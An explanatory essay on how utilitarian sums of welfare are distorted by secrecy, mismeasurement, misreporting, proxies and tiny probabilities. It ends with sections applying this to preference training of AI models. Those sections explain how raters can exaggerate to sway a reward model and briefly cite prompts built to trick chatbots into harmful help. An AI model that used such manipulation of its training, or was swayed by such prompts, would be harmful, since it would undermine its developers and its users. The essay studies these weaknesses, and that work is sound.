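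Hare's example of the border guards is a partial answer. Many people would feel guilty about that lie without doubting that they should tell it, so their feelings can evidently conflict with their convictions. But the smuggler has already decided to break the rule. Clara has to follow it while she is tempted, which is when thinking of it as only a useful device is most likely to weaken its influence on her. Sen and Williams treat this partly as an empirical question, asking how far people's ideals would survive if people knew those ideals were basically instruments. If that knowledge made many people less reliable, a utilitarian would have a reason not to teach it to them.

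### An elite that calculates for others

Teaching the rules while concealing the theory behind them would divide society into people who calculate and people who obey. Sen and Williams call this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. A utilitarian elite would control a society in which most people might not share its beliefs. Sen and Williams think few utilitarians would welcome this, but doubt that Hare's theory leaves a realistic alternative.

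Sidgwick had already accepted part of this conclusion. In a passage that Pomona College reproduces, he wrote that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to reject some utilitarian conclusions, or even to avoid the whole system if its complicated calculations were likely to lead them astray. He also thought that secrecy could sometimes make an otherwise wrong act right, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Philosophers call such a moral theory esoteric. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it when deciding what to do.

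A recent example concerns climate change, where one person's emissions make so little difference that a utilitarian may struggle to explain why she should reduce them. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate, Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, propose that consequentialists should promote "faux principles" against contributing to climate change, exaggerate some of their own principles, and avoid criticising other people's principles that have the same effect. This might reduce emissions, but they published the proposal, and people who learn that philosophers are exaggerating may stop believing them even when they are not.

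Hare answered the charge of elitism by arguing that everybody should learn both levels of moral thinking as far as they can. His ideal educator teaches children good rules and teaches them to question those rules. Nobody then needs to be deceived, though people who are better at critical thinking will have more influence over which rules the rest adopt.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick more directly in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that a consequentialist has to accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*, that they also accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. The obvious reason is that secret acts, when discovered, often do great harm by destroying trust in whoever was responsible.

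The evidence about self-serving judgement gives utilitarians another reason to distrust an elite. An official who estimates that deceiving the public would do slightly more good is in much the same position as Clara, especially if the deception also protects his job. His errors would affect far more people than hers, and secrecy would prevent anyone outside his office from correcting them. A rule against deceiving the public may therefore produce more welfare than the judgement of intelligent and well-meaning officials.

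This argument would not satisfy everyone who objects to Government House utilitarianism. It implies that the deception is wrong because the officials are likely to be mistaken, so the deception would be permissible if they were reliably right. Many critics think that people are entitled to know the principles on which others govern them, even if they would be better off not knowing.

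## How measurement, misreporting and error corrupt the total

An impartial official who adds correctly can still fund the wrong scheme, because the figures she has to use, which other people measured, reported or guessed, may be wrong. A corrupted total is a sum whose inputs, weights or boundaries are wrong, so that the option with the highest total does not produce the most welfare. Rechecking the arithmetic will not reveal these errors, because they were made before the figures were added.

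### Comparing minds

Many English economists of the early twentieth century agreed with Bentham that an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, and concluded that taxing the rich to help the poor would increase total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked this argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He agreed that a person values each extra pound less as their income rises, but denied that this lets us compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

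Robbins argued that if two economists disagree about which of two goods a man prefers at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking the two men is useless, because each may insist that he gets more and neither can look into the other's mind. He wrote that testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction".

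Western governments assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. Robbins considered this a convenient convention. He imagined someone from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. People could call the claim hateful but could not refute it. In a welfare sum, the claim would give each member of the higher caste a weight of ten. If the hundred people in scheme A belonged to that caste, A's total would be 3,000, far above B's.

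Robbins did not want governments to weight people by caste. Mises Wire, a free-market economics site, quotes him describing his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and calling most calculations that do not treat people as equals morally revolting. He objected only to economists who presented a moral assumption as a scientific finding.

Harsanyi later conceded that no observation could verify his similarity postulate, so he and Robbins agreed about the limits of the evidence. But people of different castes have the same kind of nervous system and react similarly to hunger and injury, which is some evidence against a tenfold difference in their capacity for happiness.

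Many economists nevertheless stopped comparing different people's welfare. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* explains that from the 1930s they mostly used "utility" for an ordering of preferences, which cannot be added up because it shows what someone prefers but not by how much. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, describes how economists then asked only whether a change could benefit someone without harming anyone else. This test avoids Robbins's objection, but it cannot guide the choice between A and B, where somebody loses either way.

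### Reading a happiness scale

Surveys can ask people directly how happy they are, but the answers give only an order. One well-known American survey offers the choices "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and nobody knows how far apart they are.

Suppose all ten people in one village are pretty happy, while in another village four are not too happy and six are very happy. If "not too happy" scores 0, "pretty happy" 1 and "very happy" 2, the first village averages 1 and the second 1.2, so the second is happier. But if "very happy" is only slightly better than "pretty happy" and scores 1.25, the three answers stay in the same order, but the second village's average falls to 0.75 and the first is happier.

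Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed how general this problem is. Researchers often assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve and estimate the curve from the answers. Bond and Lang proved that this settles which group has the higher average only if happiness is exactly as spread out in one group as in the other. Otherwise another scale reverses the result. For example, one could replace each person's happiness *h* with e^h, which gives a happier person a larger number just as *h* does. If *h* has mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of spread), the new average is

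e^(μ + σ²/2)

Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 2. The first group has the higher average on the original scale. On the new scale the second group does, with an average of e^1.8, or about 6.0, compared with e^1.5, or about 4.5, for the first.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang also re-examined nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness and the claim that people are least happy in middle age. Plausible changes of scale reversed the standard result in all nine.

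In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, Plant (2020) replies that people answer surveys in order to be understood, so they try to use a scale as they expect others to. He compares them to strangers who have to meet in New York without agreeing on a place, many of whom would choose Grand Central Station at noon. On a scale from 0 to 10, he thinks the obvious choice is equal steps between the lowest and highest levels that people reach in practice. If everyone makes that choice, a point means the same for each of them. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, also argue that people use such scales in roughly equal steps, and they found reversals impossible or implausible for many characteristics in German data.

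Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used the speed of people's survey answers as evidence of how happy they are. Someone who is very happy should choose "happy" faster than someone who is only just happy. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, those who gave a more extreme answer to a follow-up question had answered the original question faster. Response times therefore give some information about how happiness varies among people who chose the same answer. When the question had two possible answers, this was enough to rank groups confidently by their satisfaction with work and social life, but only sometimes by their overall happiness. With three possible answers, it was not enough to rank them at all.

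The most extensive reply comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised 2026). They asked people in Britain and the United States to place the numbers of a life-satisfaction scale along a line, spaced to match how they had used the scale. On an index where 0 means equal gaps and 1 means that a single gap takes up the whole line, the average was about 0.17. They then reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers. If the answers show only a rank order, about 60 per cent of the estimates could change sign under some spacing of the scale. With gaps about as unequal as people reported, 25 per cent could, including almost none of the statistically significant estimates that the papers relied on.

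These results largely answer the charge that happiness research cannot distinguish good from bad. They are less helpful to a utilitarian, because the relative sizes of the effects were much more fragile. For example, the income needed to make up for losing a job changed substantially even under plausible readings. We already know that A and B both do some good, but B is the better choice only if each of the ten people gains more than ten times as much as each of the hundred, and a scale with uneven steps may not be able to show that. One person's whole scale may also cover more happiness than another's. Plant notes that such differences cancel out in a large group if they are random, but not if they come from something its members share, such as their culture.

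### Preferences shaped by hardship

A person can report her preferences accurately and still give a misleading picture of her welfare. In a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare means getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without them. Elster objected that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so his indifference cannot justify keeping them out of his reach.

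Sen thought that people in lasting poverty often learn to want little, because constant longing would make their lives unbearable. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) he described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen thought the widows had come to expect less, and he doubted that they were so much healthier, since women there were generally more deprived than men.

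Suppose the ten people in B have been blind for years and say that recovering their sight would be worth 20 units each instead of 40. B's total falls to 200, so A now has the higher total. Whether 20 is wrong depends on what welfare is. If they would come to enjoy sight as much as anyone, their forecast is wrong and even a hedonist should correct it. If they have adapted so well that sight would add little to their happiness, a hedonist has to accept the lower figure, but someone who counts sight as good in itself does not. Letting officials replace the figure whenever it seems too low would also be risky, because sighted people may overestimate how unhappy blind people are.

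Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2010) argue in *Welfare as Happiness* against relying on preferences, because people often choose things that fail to make them happy. Philosophers who define welfare as getting what one wants exclude such mistaken preferences "by fiat". Bronsteen and colleagues think it would be simpler to define welfare as happiness and measure that. This would help with the problem of bad choices, but it does not answer Sen's objection, because happiness can also adapt to deprivation.

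### Preferences for other people's harm

Suppose 1,000 spectators each gain 1 unit of welfare from watching a man's public humiliation, and he loses 600. The total rises by 400, so a utilitarian who counts all welfare equally has to approve. Harsanyi avoided this conclusion by excluding hostile preferences. He argued that utilitarians care about preferences because they feel goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help him hurt another. He still counted the spectators as members of the moral community, but excluded the hostile part of their personalities from it.

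The philosopher Robert Goodin defended this kind of exclusion in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued that some preferences should be kept out of the sum, because using rights to block the worst results afterwards is not enough. People also have preferences about their preferences. A man may envy his neighbour and wish he didn't, and an official who ignores his envy may be respecting what he wants on reflection.

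Goodin's argument works for the reluctant envier but not for a spectator who is proud of his cruelty. Harsanyi's covers both, but it relies on an idea about what people owe one another as well as on how much welfare there is. Bentham was more consistent. He listed the pleasures of malevolence with the others and held that even a cruel man's pleasure, taken by itself, is good. Critics of exclusion can therefore say that Harsanyi reached a decent result by adding a second value to a theory that was supposed to need only one.

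The exclusion is also hard to apply. A tenant may resent her landlord because he is richer or because he has cheated her, and only someone with a view of what landlords owe their tenants can tell envy from a fair complaint. A utilitarian could instead count the spectators' pleasure and argue that public cruelty makes people crueller and causes more harm later. This is often true, but the argument fails if the spectators meet in secret and nobody else becomes crueller.

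Kind preferences can also distort a sum. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that if people's wishes for others count, someone with many friends receives more weight than someone with none. If ten friends each gain 1 unit from seeing Ann recover, treating her is worth 10 units more than treating Bob, who is just as ill and has nobody. Manski thinks economists should take more account of people's concern for how others fare, because leaving it out misrepresents what people value. The friends' happiness is real, so a hedonist has a reason to agree with Manski. Someone who thinks Ann and Bob have equal claims to treatment will side with Dworkin.

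### False reports

Scheme A would give a hundred people 3 units each, and scheme B would give ten people 40 each, so B has the higher total, 400 to 300. But if one of A's beneficiaries falsely reports a gain of 150, A's total becomes 99 × 3 + 150 = 447. If A is chosen on that basis, the ten people miss out on 40 units each so that the hundred can gain 3 each.

An official could protect the result by using the median, the middle report when all are put in order. If she multiplies the median in each group by the number of people in it, A scores 3 × 100 = 300 and B scores 40 × 10 = 400. A's score would change only if about half of its hundred people exaggerated. But the median also ignores honest exceptions. If the woman really would gain 150 units, perhaps because the scheme would save her life, A's true total is 447, and using the median would lead the official to pick the wrong scheme.

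Using the median also discourages lying when a group chooses an amount of something. Suppose five people want a village library to open for 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 hours a week, and each is less satisfied the further the result is from the number they want. The average is 5 hours. If the person who wants 8 hours asks for 23, the average rises to 8 and he gets what he wanted. The median is 5 whether he asks for 8 or 23, and he could move it only by asking for less than 5, which would make the result worse for him. The disadvantage is that the median does not reflect how much each person cares.

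In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that no voting method is safe from lying in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that meets these conditions:

- The rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings, without using chance.
- Voters may rank the options in any order.
- At least three of the options can win.

Under any such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The theorem does not apply to the library, because some rankings never occur among its users. Someone who wants 8 hours, for example, will not rank 2 above 5. It also does not apply to a majority vote between two options, since nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. But a vote does not record how much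 anyone gains, so if the 110 people voted on A and B, A would win by 100 votes to 10.

Economists have devised a charge that makes lying about the size of a gain unprofitable. Anyone whose report changes the result pays for the loss this causes everyone else. The gains of everyone except the woman who reported 150 total 297 under A and 400 under B. Her report switches the choice to A, so she owes the equivalent of 103 units for a gain of 3 and would do better to tell the truth. But people can't hand over units of welfare, so the charge has to be in money, and it works as intended only if money measures welfare equally well for everyone.

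### When something else stands in for welfare

Governments often measure the benefit of a policy by willingness to pay, the amount of money people would give up to have it. This is a proxy for welfare, used because it is easier to observe. Suppose a rich woman would pay $1,000 for a change that gives her 1 unit of welfare, and a poor man would pay $50 for one that gives him 5. Her change ranks higher by willingness to pay, although his does five times as much good. Each unit of her welfare counts for $1,000 and each unit of his for $10, so the method gives her welfare a hundred times the weight of his, even though no one chose that weighting.

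Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice policy that openly acknowledges this. The review accepts that such a calculation would favour moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one, but defends the method on the ground that the winners gain more than enough to compensate the losers. This defence works if somebody actually compensates them, but otherwise the poor neighbourhood is just left with fewer police. Manski finds the same gap in economic models of climate policy that measure success by the total output of the world economy. They show how much the world loses from warming but not whether the losers are rich or poor.

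Using medical spending as a proxy for need can also understate the needs of people with poor access to care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost over the following year. The study used the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital. Treatment for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than treatment for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who were equally ill. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic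 referral, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The algorithm did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a hospital that checked only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. Predicting cost alone more accurately would not have removed the disparity, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those referred automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

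Bronsteen and colleagues want governments to measure welfare by people's reports of how they feel instead of by money. This would remove the advantage that willingness to pay gives the rich. But policy would then depend on the relative sizes of effects on a happiness scale, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found the evidence on those relative sizes least secure.

### Benefits left out of the sum

Suppose the report on scheme B leaves out four of its ten people, perhaps because they live just outside the public body's area. B's total falls to 240 and A wins. Every figure in the report is accurate, but the boundary is in the wrong place. The liver score's five-year limit was the same kind of mistake, because it left out later years of life.

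In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health gains from reducing ozone and fine particles, two air pollutants that can contribute to premature death. The change first appeared in a rule on emissions from new power-plant turbines. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) reported that an analysis of the 2024 proposal had valued the health benefits at up to $670 million, but that the agency prepared no such estimate for the final rule. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the agency's air office would follow the same policy in all its new rules. The EPA would still estimate the amount of pollution, but not the money value of reducing it (ABC News, 2026).

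The agency said that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially as emissions have fallen and the effects of pollution have become more uncertain. It said it would consider other ways of describing the uncertainty and have any new methods peer reviewed.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, was among the critics. Its *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defends the peer-reviewed methods that the EPA had used for decades and objects that the new analysis considers only the costs to industry. The lung specialist Mary Rice said in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) that she was worried about the effects on people's health.

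The EPA is right that a single figure can hide a great deal of uncertainty, but it could have published a range. If a benefit probably lies between $200 million and $1 billion and the agency leaves it blank, readers comparing costs with benefits are likely to treat it as zero, which is below the whole range. The costs to industry are forecasts too, and the agency still gave those in dollars, so uncertainty doesn't justify leaving out only the benefits.

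The missing figures did not directly weaken the limits on turbines. *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Clean Air Act bases those limits on the best available technology, not on a comparison of costs and health benefits. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. Presidential orders require the comparison for major rules, but courts do not enforce them. The missing figures therefore mainly affect the agency's priorities and what the public knows.

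Effects left out of a calculation could be large enough to change its verdict. In September 2026 the EPA repealed limits on greenhouse gases from power plants, which would also have reduced other pollutants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double what the EPA expected the repeal to save. If this is even roughly correct, the repeal looks worthwhile only to someone who leaves out those health benefits.

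### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even honest, unbiased estimates can also mislead an official when she uses them to choose between schemes. Suppose ten schemes would each produce exactly 300 units, and her estimate of each has a standard error of 10, so about two thirds of such estimates fall within 10 units of the truth. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and she picks the scheme with the highest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so she will expect about 315 units from the scheme she picks but get only 300.

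In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse with more options, and the winner is overrated by about 6 units on average with two schemes and by about 25 with a hundred.

When the schemes are equal, the official loses nothing by picking any of them. She loses welfare when the schemes differ and some estimates are rougher than others, because a rough estimate is more likely to be far too high. The correction is to move each estimate towards what schemes of that kind usually achieve, and to move the rougher ones further:

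corrected estimate = m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here x is the original estimate, σ is its standard error, m is the average value of similar schemes, and τ is the standard deviation of their true values. Suppose m is 300 and τ is 10. An estimate of 320 with a standard error of 10 moves halfway towards the average, to 310. An estimate of 350 with a standard error of 30 moves nine tenths of the way, to 305, so the scheme that looked worse is now the better choice. For the ten equal schemes, τ is 0 and every estimate moves all the way to 300.

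If m and τ are right, the corrected estimate for the chosen scheme is correct on average. But an official has to learn them from past schemes, and a new scheme may be unlike them. For example, the correction would have made the first effective vaccine look much less valuable than it was. A simpler safeguard is to test the winning scheme again and rely only on the new results, because luck in the second test played no part in the choice.

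### Tiny chances of enormous value

The usual method of multiplying each benefit by its probability can let one very unlikely outcome decide which scheme is funded. Imagine a scheme C with a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a quadrillion (10¹⁵) units of welfare, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 1,000 units, compared with 400 for B. Someone who maximises expected welfare has to fund C, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing and ten people will stay blind. No official could tell a chance of one in a trillion from one in ten trillion, but at the lower probability C is worth only 100 units, less than B.

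Weighing a promised benefit by its probability gives people a reason to make extravagant claims. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Blaise Pascal, a founder of probability theory, for his wallet and promises him a vast reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But however low Pascal sets the probability, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

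Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that the correction for rough estimates deals with many such cases. If the standard error of an estimate is as large as the estimate itself, while m is still 300 and τ is still 10, an estimate of 1,000 units raises the corrected value above 300 by only about 0.07, and an estimate of a million raises it by even less. But this assumes that the true values of schemes follow a bell curve, on which extreme successes are almost impossible. If a few past schemes did thousands of times more good than the rest, the formula gives large estimates too little weight.

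The correction does not help when everyone knows the probability exactly, as in a fair lottery. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* why it is hard to reject such gambles. Suppose someone exchanges 400 units for certain for a 99.9 per cent chance of 400,000. Each further exchange reduces the chance by a thousandth of itself and multiplies the prize by a thousand. Each one seems sensible, but after about 27,600 of them, the chance of winning anything is less than one in a trillion. As with Norcross's chain from death to headaches, a critic has to find an exchange where a slightly smaller chance outweighs any increase in the prize, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

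People who maximise expected welfare do best over many independent choices, which is a good reason to accept ordinary risks. A utilitarian might defend the gamble in the same way, but nobody will face enough one-in-a-trillion gambles for the wins to make up for the losses.

Someone could instead ignore chances below some limit. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But if a factory exposes each of a million people to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, about ten people will die even though every individual risk falls below Buffon's limit. An official can avoid this mistake by considering the million risks together, but she then has to decide which other small risks to include. A safety improvement with a one-in-20,000 chance of preventing a disaster at one factory falls below the limit, while the same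 improvement at a thousand factories has about a 5 per cent chance of preventing at least one disaster.

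## What training on human preferences adds up

Companies that train AI models on people's choices combine many preferences into a single number, much as an official adds up welfare to compare two schemes. The official knows she is adding up welfare, but in training, the method determines how much each preference counts without anyone choosing the weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or preference training, as the standard way to align the most advanced models with what people want.

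### From comparisons to a score

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, outline how preference training changes what it writes:

1. Raters see a prompt with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers pool all the choices and fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. They adjust it until the scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible.
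3. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It makes a person's chance of choosing answer x over answer y depend only on how much better she finds x:

chance of choosing x = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

Here u(x) and u(y) are the values she places on the two answers. If they are equal, she chooses x half the time. If u(x) is higher by 1 unit, she chooses x 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3 units, 95 per cent. At 10 units she almost never chooses y.

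The reward model applies this formula to everyone at once, giving each answer a single score instead of using each person's own values. This is reasonable if people agree and their choices differ only through carelessness. If they disagree, the scores describe what *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls a "mythical user", whose preferences best explain all the choices but may not match any real person's.

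### Three mild preferences and one strong one

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an imagined chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose answer x leaves the grant out and answer y explains it. Three students prefer x by 1 unit each because it is shorter, and a fourth prefers y by 10 units because she cannot afford college without the grant.

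Each of the three students chooses x 73 per cent of the time, and the fourth almost never does. If all four compare the answers equally often, x wins about 55 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model fits this by scoring x about 0.19 higher than y, and a language model trained to get the highest score leaves out the grant. But the three students together gain 3 units from x, while the fourth gains 10 from y, so the total is 7 units higher with y.

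*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if 70 per cent of people prefer x to y by 1 unit, x gets the higher score no matter how much the other 30 per cent would lose by getting x instead of y.

This happens because the formula flattens out as preferences get stronger. If one of the three students came to prefer x by 2 units instead of 1, her chance of choosing it would rise from 73 to 88 per cent. If the fourth student came to prefer y by 11 units instead of 10, her chance of choosing it would rise by about 0.003 percentage points. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under certain statistical assumptions, standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. People get less weight in this average the more predictable their choices are, so in effect those who care most get the least weight.

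Prioritarians also discount large gains, but for people who are already well off. The Bradley–Terry formula discounts a strong preference even when the poorest person in the group has it. In this example, it also discounts it more heavily than the prioritarians' square root does. If all four students start at zero, y still wins under the square-root formula, by about 3.2 to 3.

The formula also counts a more consistent choice as a stronger preference. But someone might choose a correctly spelt answer over a misspelt one every time without caring much, while a patient might waver between two treatments because the decision matters so much to her. Comparing the fourth student's 10 units with another student's 1 is therefore no easier than comparing the readings of two unchecked thermometers.

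### What exaggeration can gain

Flattening has the advantage of limiting how much one person can change the result by exaggerating. In the choice between schemes A and B, one person changed the result by falsely claiming a gain of 150 units. A rater can do no more than choose the same answer every time, and the fourth student already does that. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that an AI that served whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so limiting such people's influence is sometimes welcome.

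People with mild preferences can still gain by exaggerating. If the three students always chose x, its share would rise from 55 to 75 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any rater whose choices waver can gain by acting as if she cared more. Their proof assumes that the trained model gives each answer as often as the scores predict, rather than always giving the one with the highest score. The possible gain shrinks as raters become more decisive.

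Small exaggerations by many people can do a lot of damage. Suppose six people prefer x by 1 unit and four prefer y by 10. If everyone chooses honestly, x wins 44 per cent of the comparisons and y gets the higher score. If the six always choose x, it wins 60 per cent, and the group gets the answer that is worse by 34 units in total.

### A Borda count

When there are more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers are available. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often, standard training ranks answers as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the options, and an option gets a point for each option ranked below it.

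Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

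Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists it among the known failures that preference training inherits from the Borda count. A utilitarian need not agree. Red produces more welfare if the three people who prefer blue also like red almost as much, while the other two detest blue. She would object instead that the count gives red the same 7 points when the three detest red and the other two hardly care.

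Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why ranking answers by Borda score can fail to match average welfare. An answer's Borda score is its average percentile in people's rankings. Information that lets a student go to college and a joke that she slightly prefers to the alternatives could each be at the top of someone's ranking, and would then count equally. The Borda ranking matches average welfare if people's departures from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers. Without a condition like this, no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

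A Borda count also rewards misreporting, as expected from the general theorem on voting. If two of the three people who like blue best falsely rank green above red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers. A perfect method scores 1. If each student's less preferred answer counts as zero, y gives the four students an average of 2.5 units and x gives them 0.75, a ratio of about 3.3.

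In their model, every user gives each answer a value between 0 and 1, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably users choose the answer they value more. Dividing the students' units by 10 and setting β to 10 reproduces the example.

Gölz and colleagues compare standard training with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. With the five people above, it would always answer blue. If preferences went round in a circle, so that most people preferred red to blue, blue to green and green to red by equal margins, it would give each colour a third of the time. The distortion of this method is exactly

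β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

and no method can guarantee a lower figure when each user makes only one comparison. For standard training, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this number, provided that the language model is free to give any answer.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
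|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

As β grows, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. But Nash learning doesn't help the fourth student because, with only two answers available, it picks the one that wins 55 per cent of the time, like standard training.

Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce identical data. Suppose 32 per cent of people gain 10 units from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the other 68 per cent gain 1 unit from every answer except that one. The minority's strong preference and the majority's mild one balance almost exactly, and every comparison splits about evenly. The special answer gives an average of 3.2 units and each of the others about 0.7, but nothing in the data shows which answer is special, so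 any method has to guess. If each person made many comparisons, a method could look for people who always choose the same answer. Standard training and Nash learning pool the data instead, and Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of these methods is no lower when each person makes many comparisons.

The penalty for straying from the original model can make standard training far worse. Suppose almost everyone gains 10 units from answer c, 1 from a and nothing from b, while one person in 5,000 gains 10 from b and nothing from the others. If a and b are nearly always compared with c, a wins about 2.2 in 10,000 comparisons and b about 2.5, so b gets the higher score. That does no harm as long as the language model can answer c. But if the original model hardly ever answered c, the penalty rules it out, and training favours b over a, although a produces about 500 times as much welfare.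 Nash learning compares the permitted answers with each other and keeps the same guarantee as before.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. The title of a 2026 follow-up, listed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), calls standard training "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Disagreement between people is one source of loss, but Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons can mislead even with a single rater who makes no mistakes. Suppose a quick method of solving problems earns 10, 10 and 0 units on three questions, and a careful method earns 9 on each. The quick method wins two comparisons out of three, but the careful one produces 27 units instead of 20. They propose having people score answers as well as rank them, which brings back the problems of happiness scales.

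### Fitting the scores differently

Aouad and colleagues propose a small change to the second step. Their sign estimator fits scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how confident each prediction is. It recovers the right ranking if disagreement is symmetrical, meaning that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. In that case, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average welfare.

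They tested the sign estimator on 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers and 200 simulated people, played by a language model using survey answers from real Americans. Standard training got the group's true average preference wrong on roughly 13 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator on fewer than 8 per cent. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. It still fails for the four students, whose disagreement is very lopsided, because it would favour x for winning most of the comparisons.

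Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

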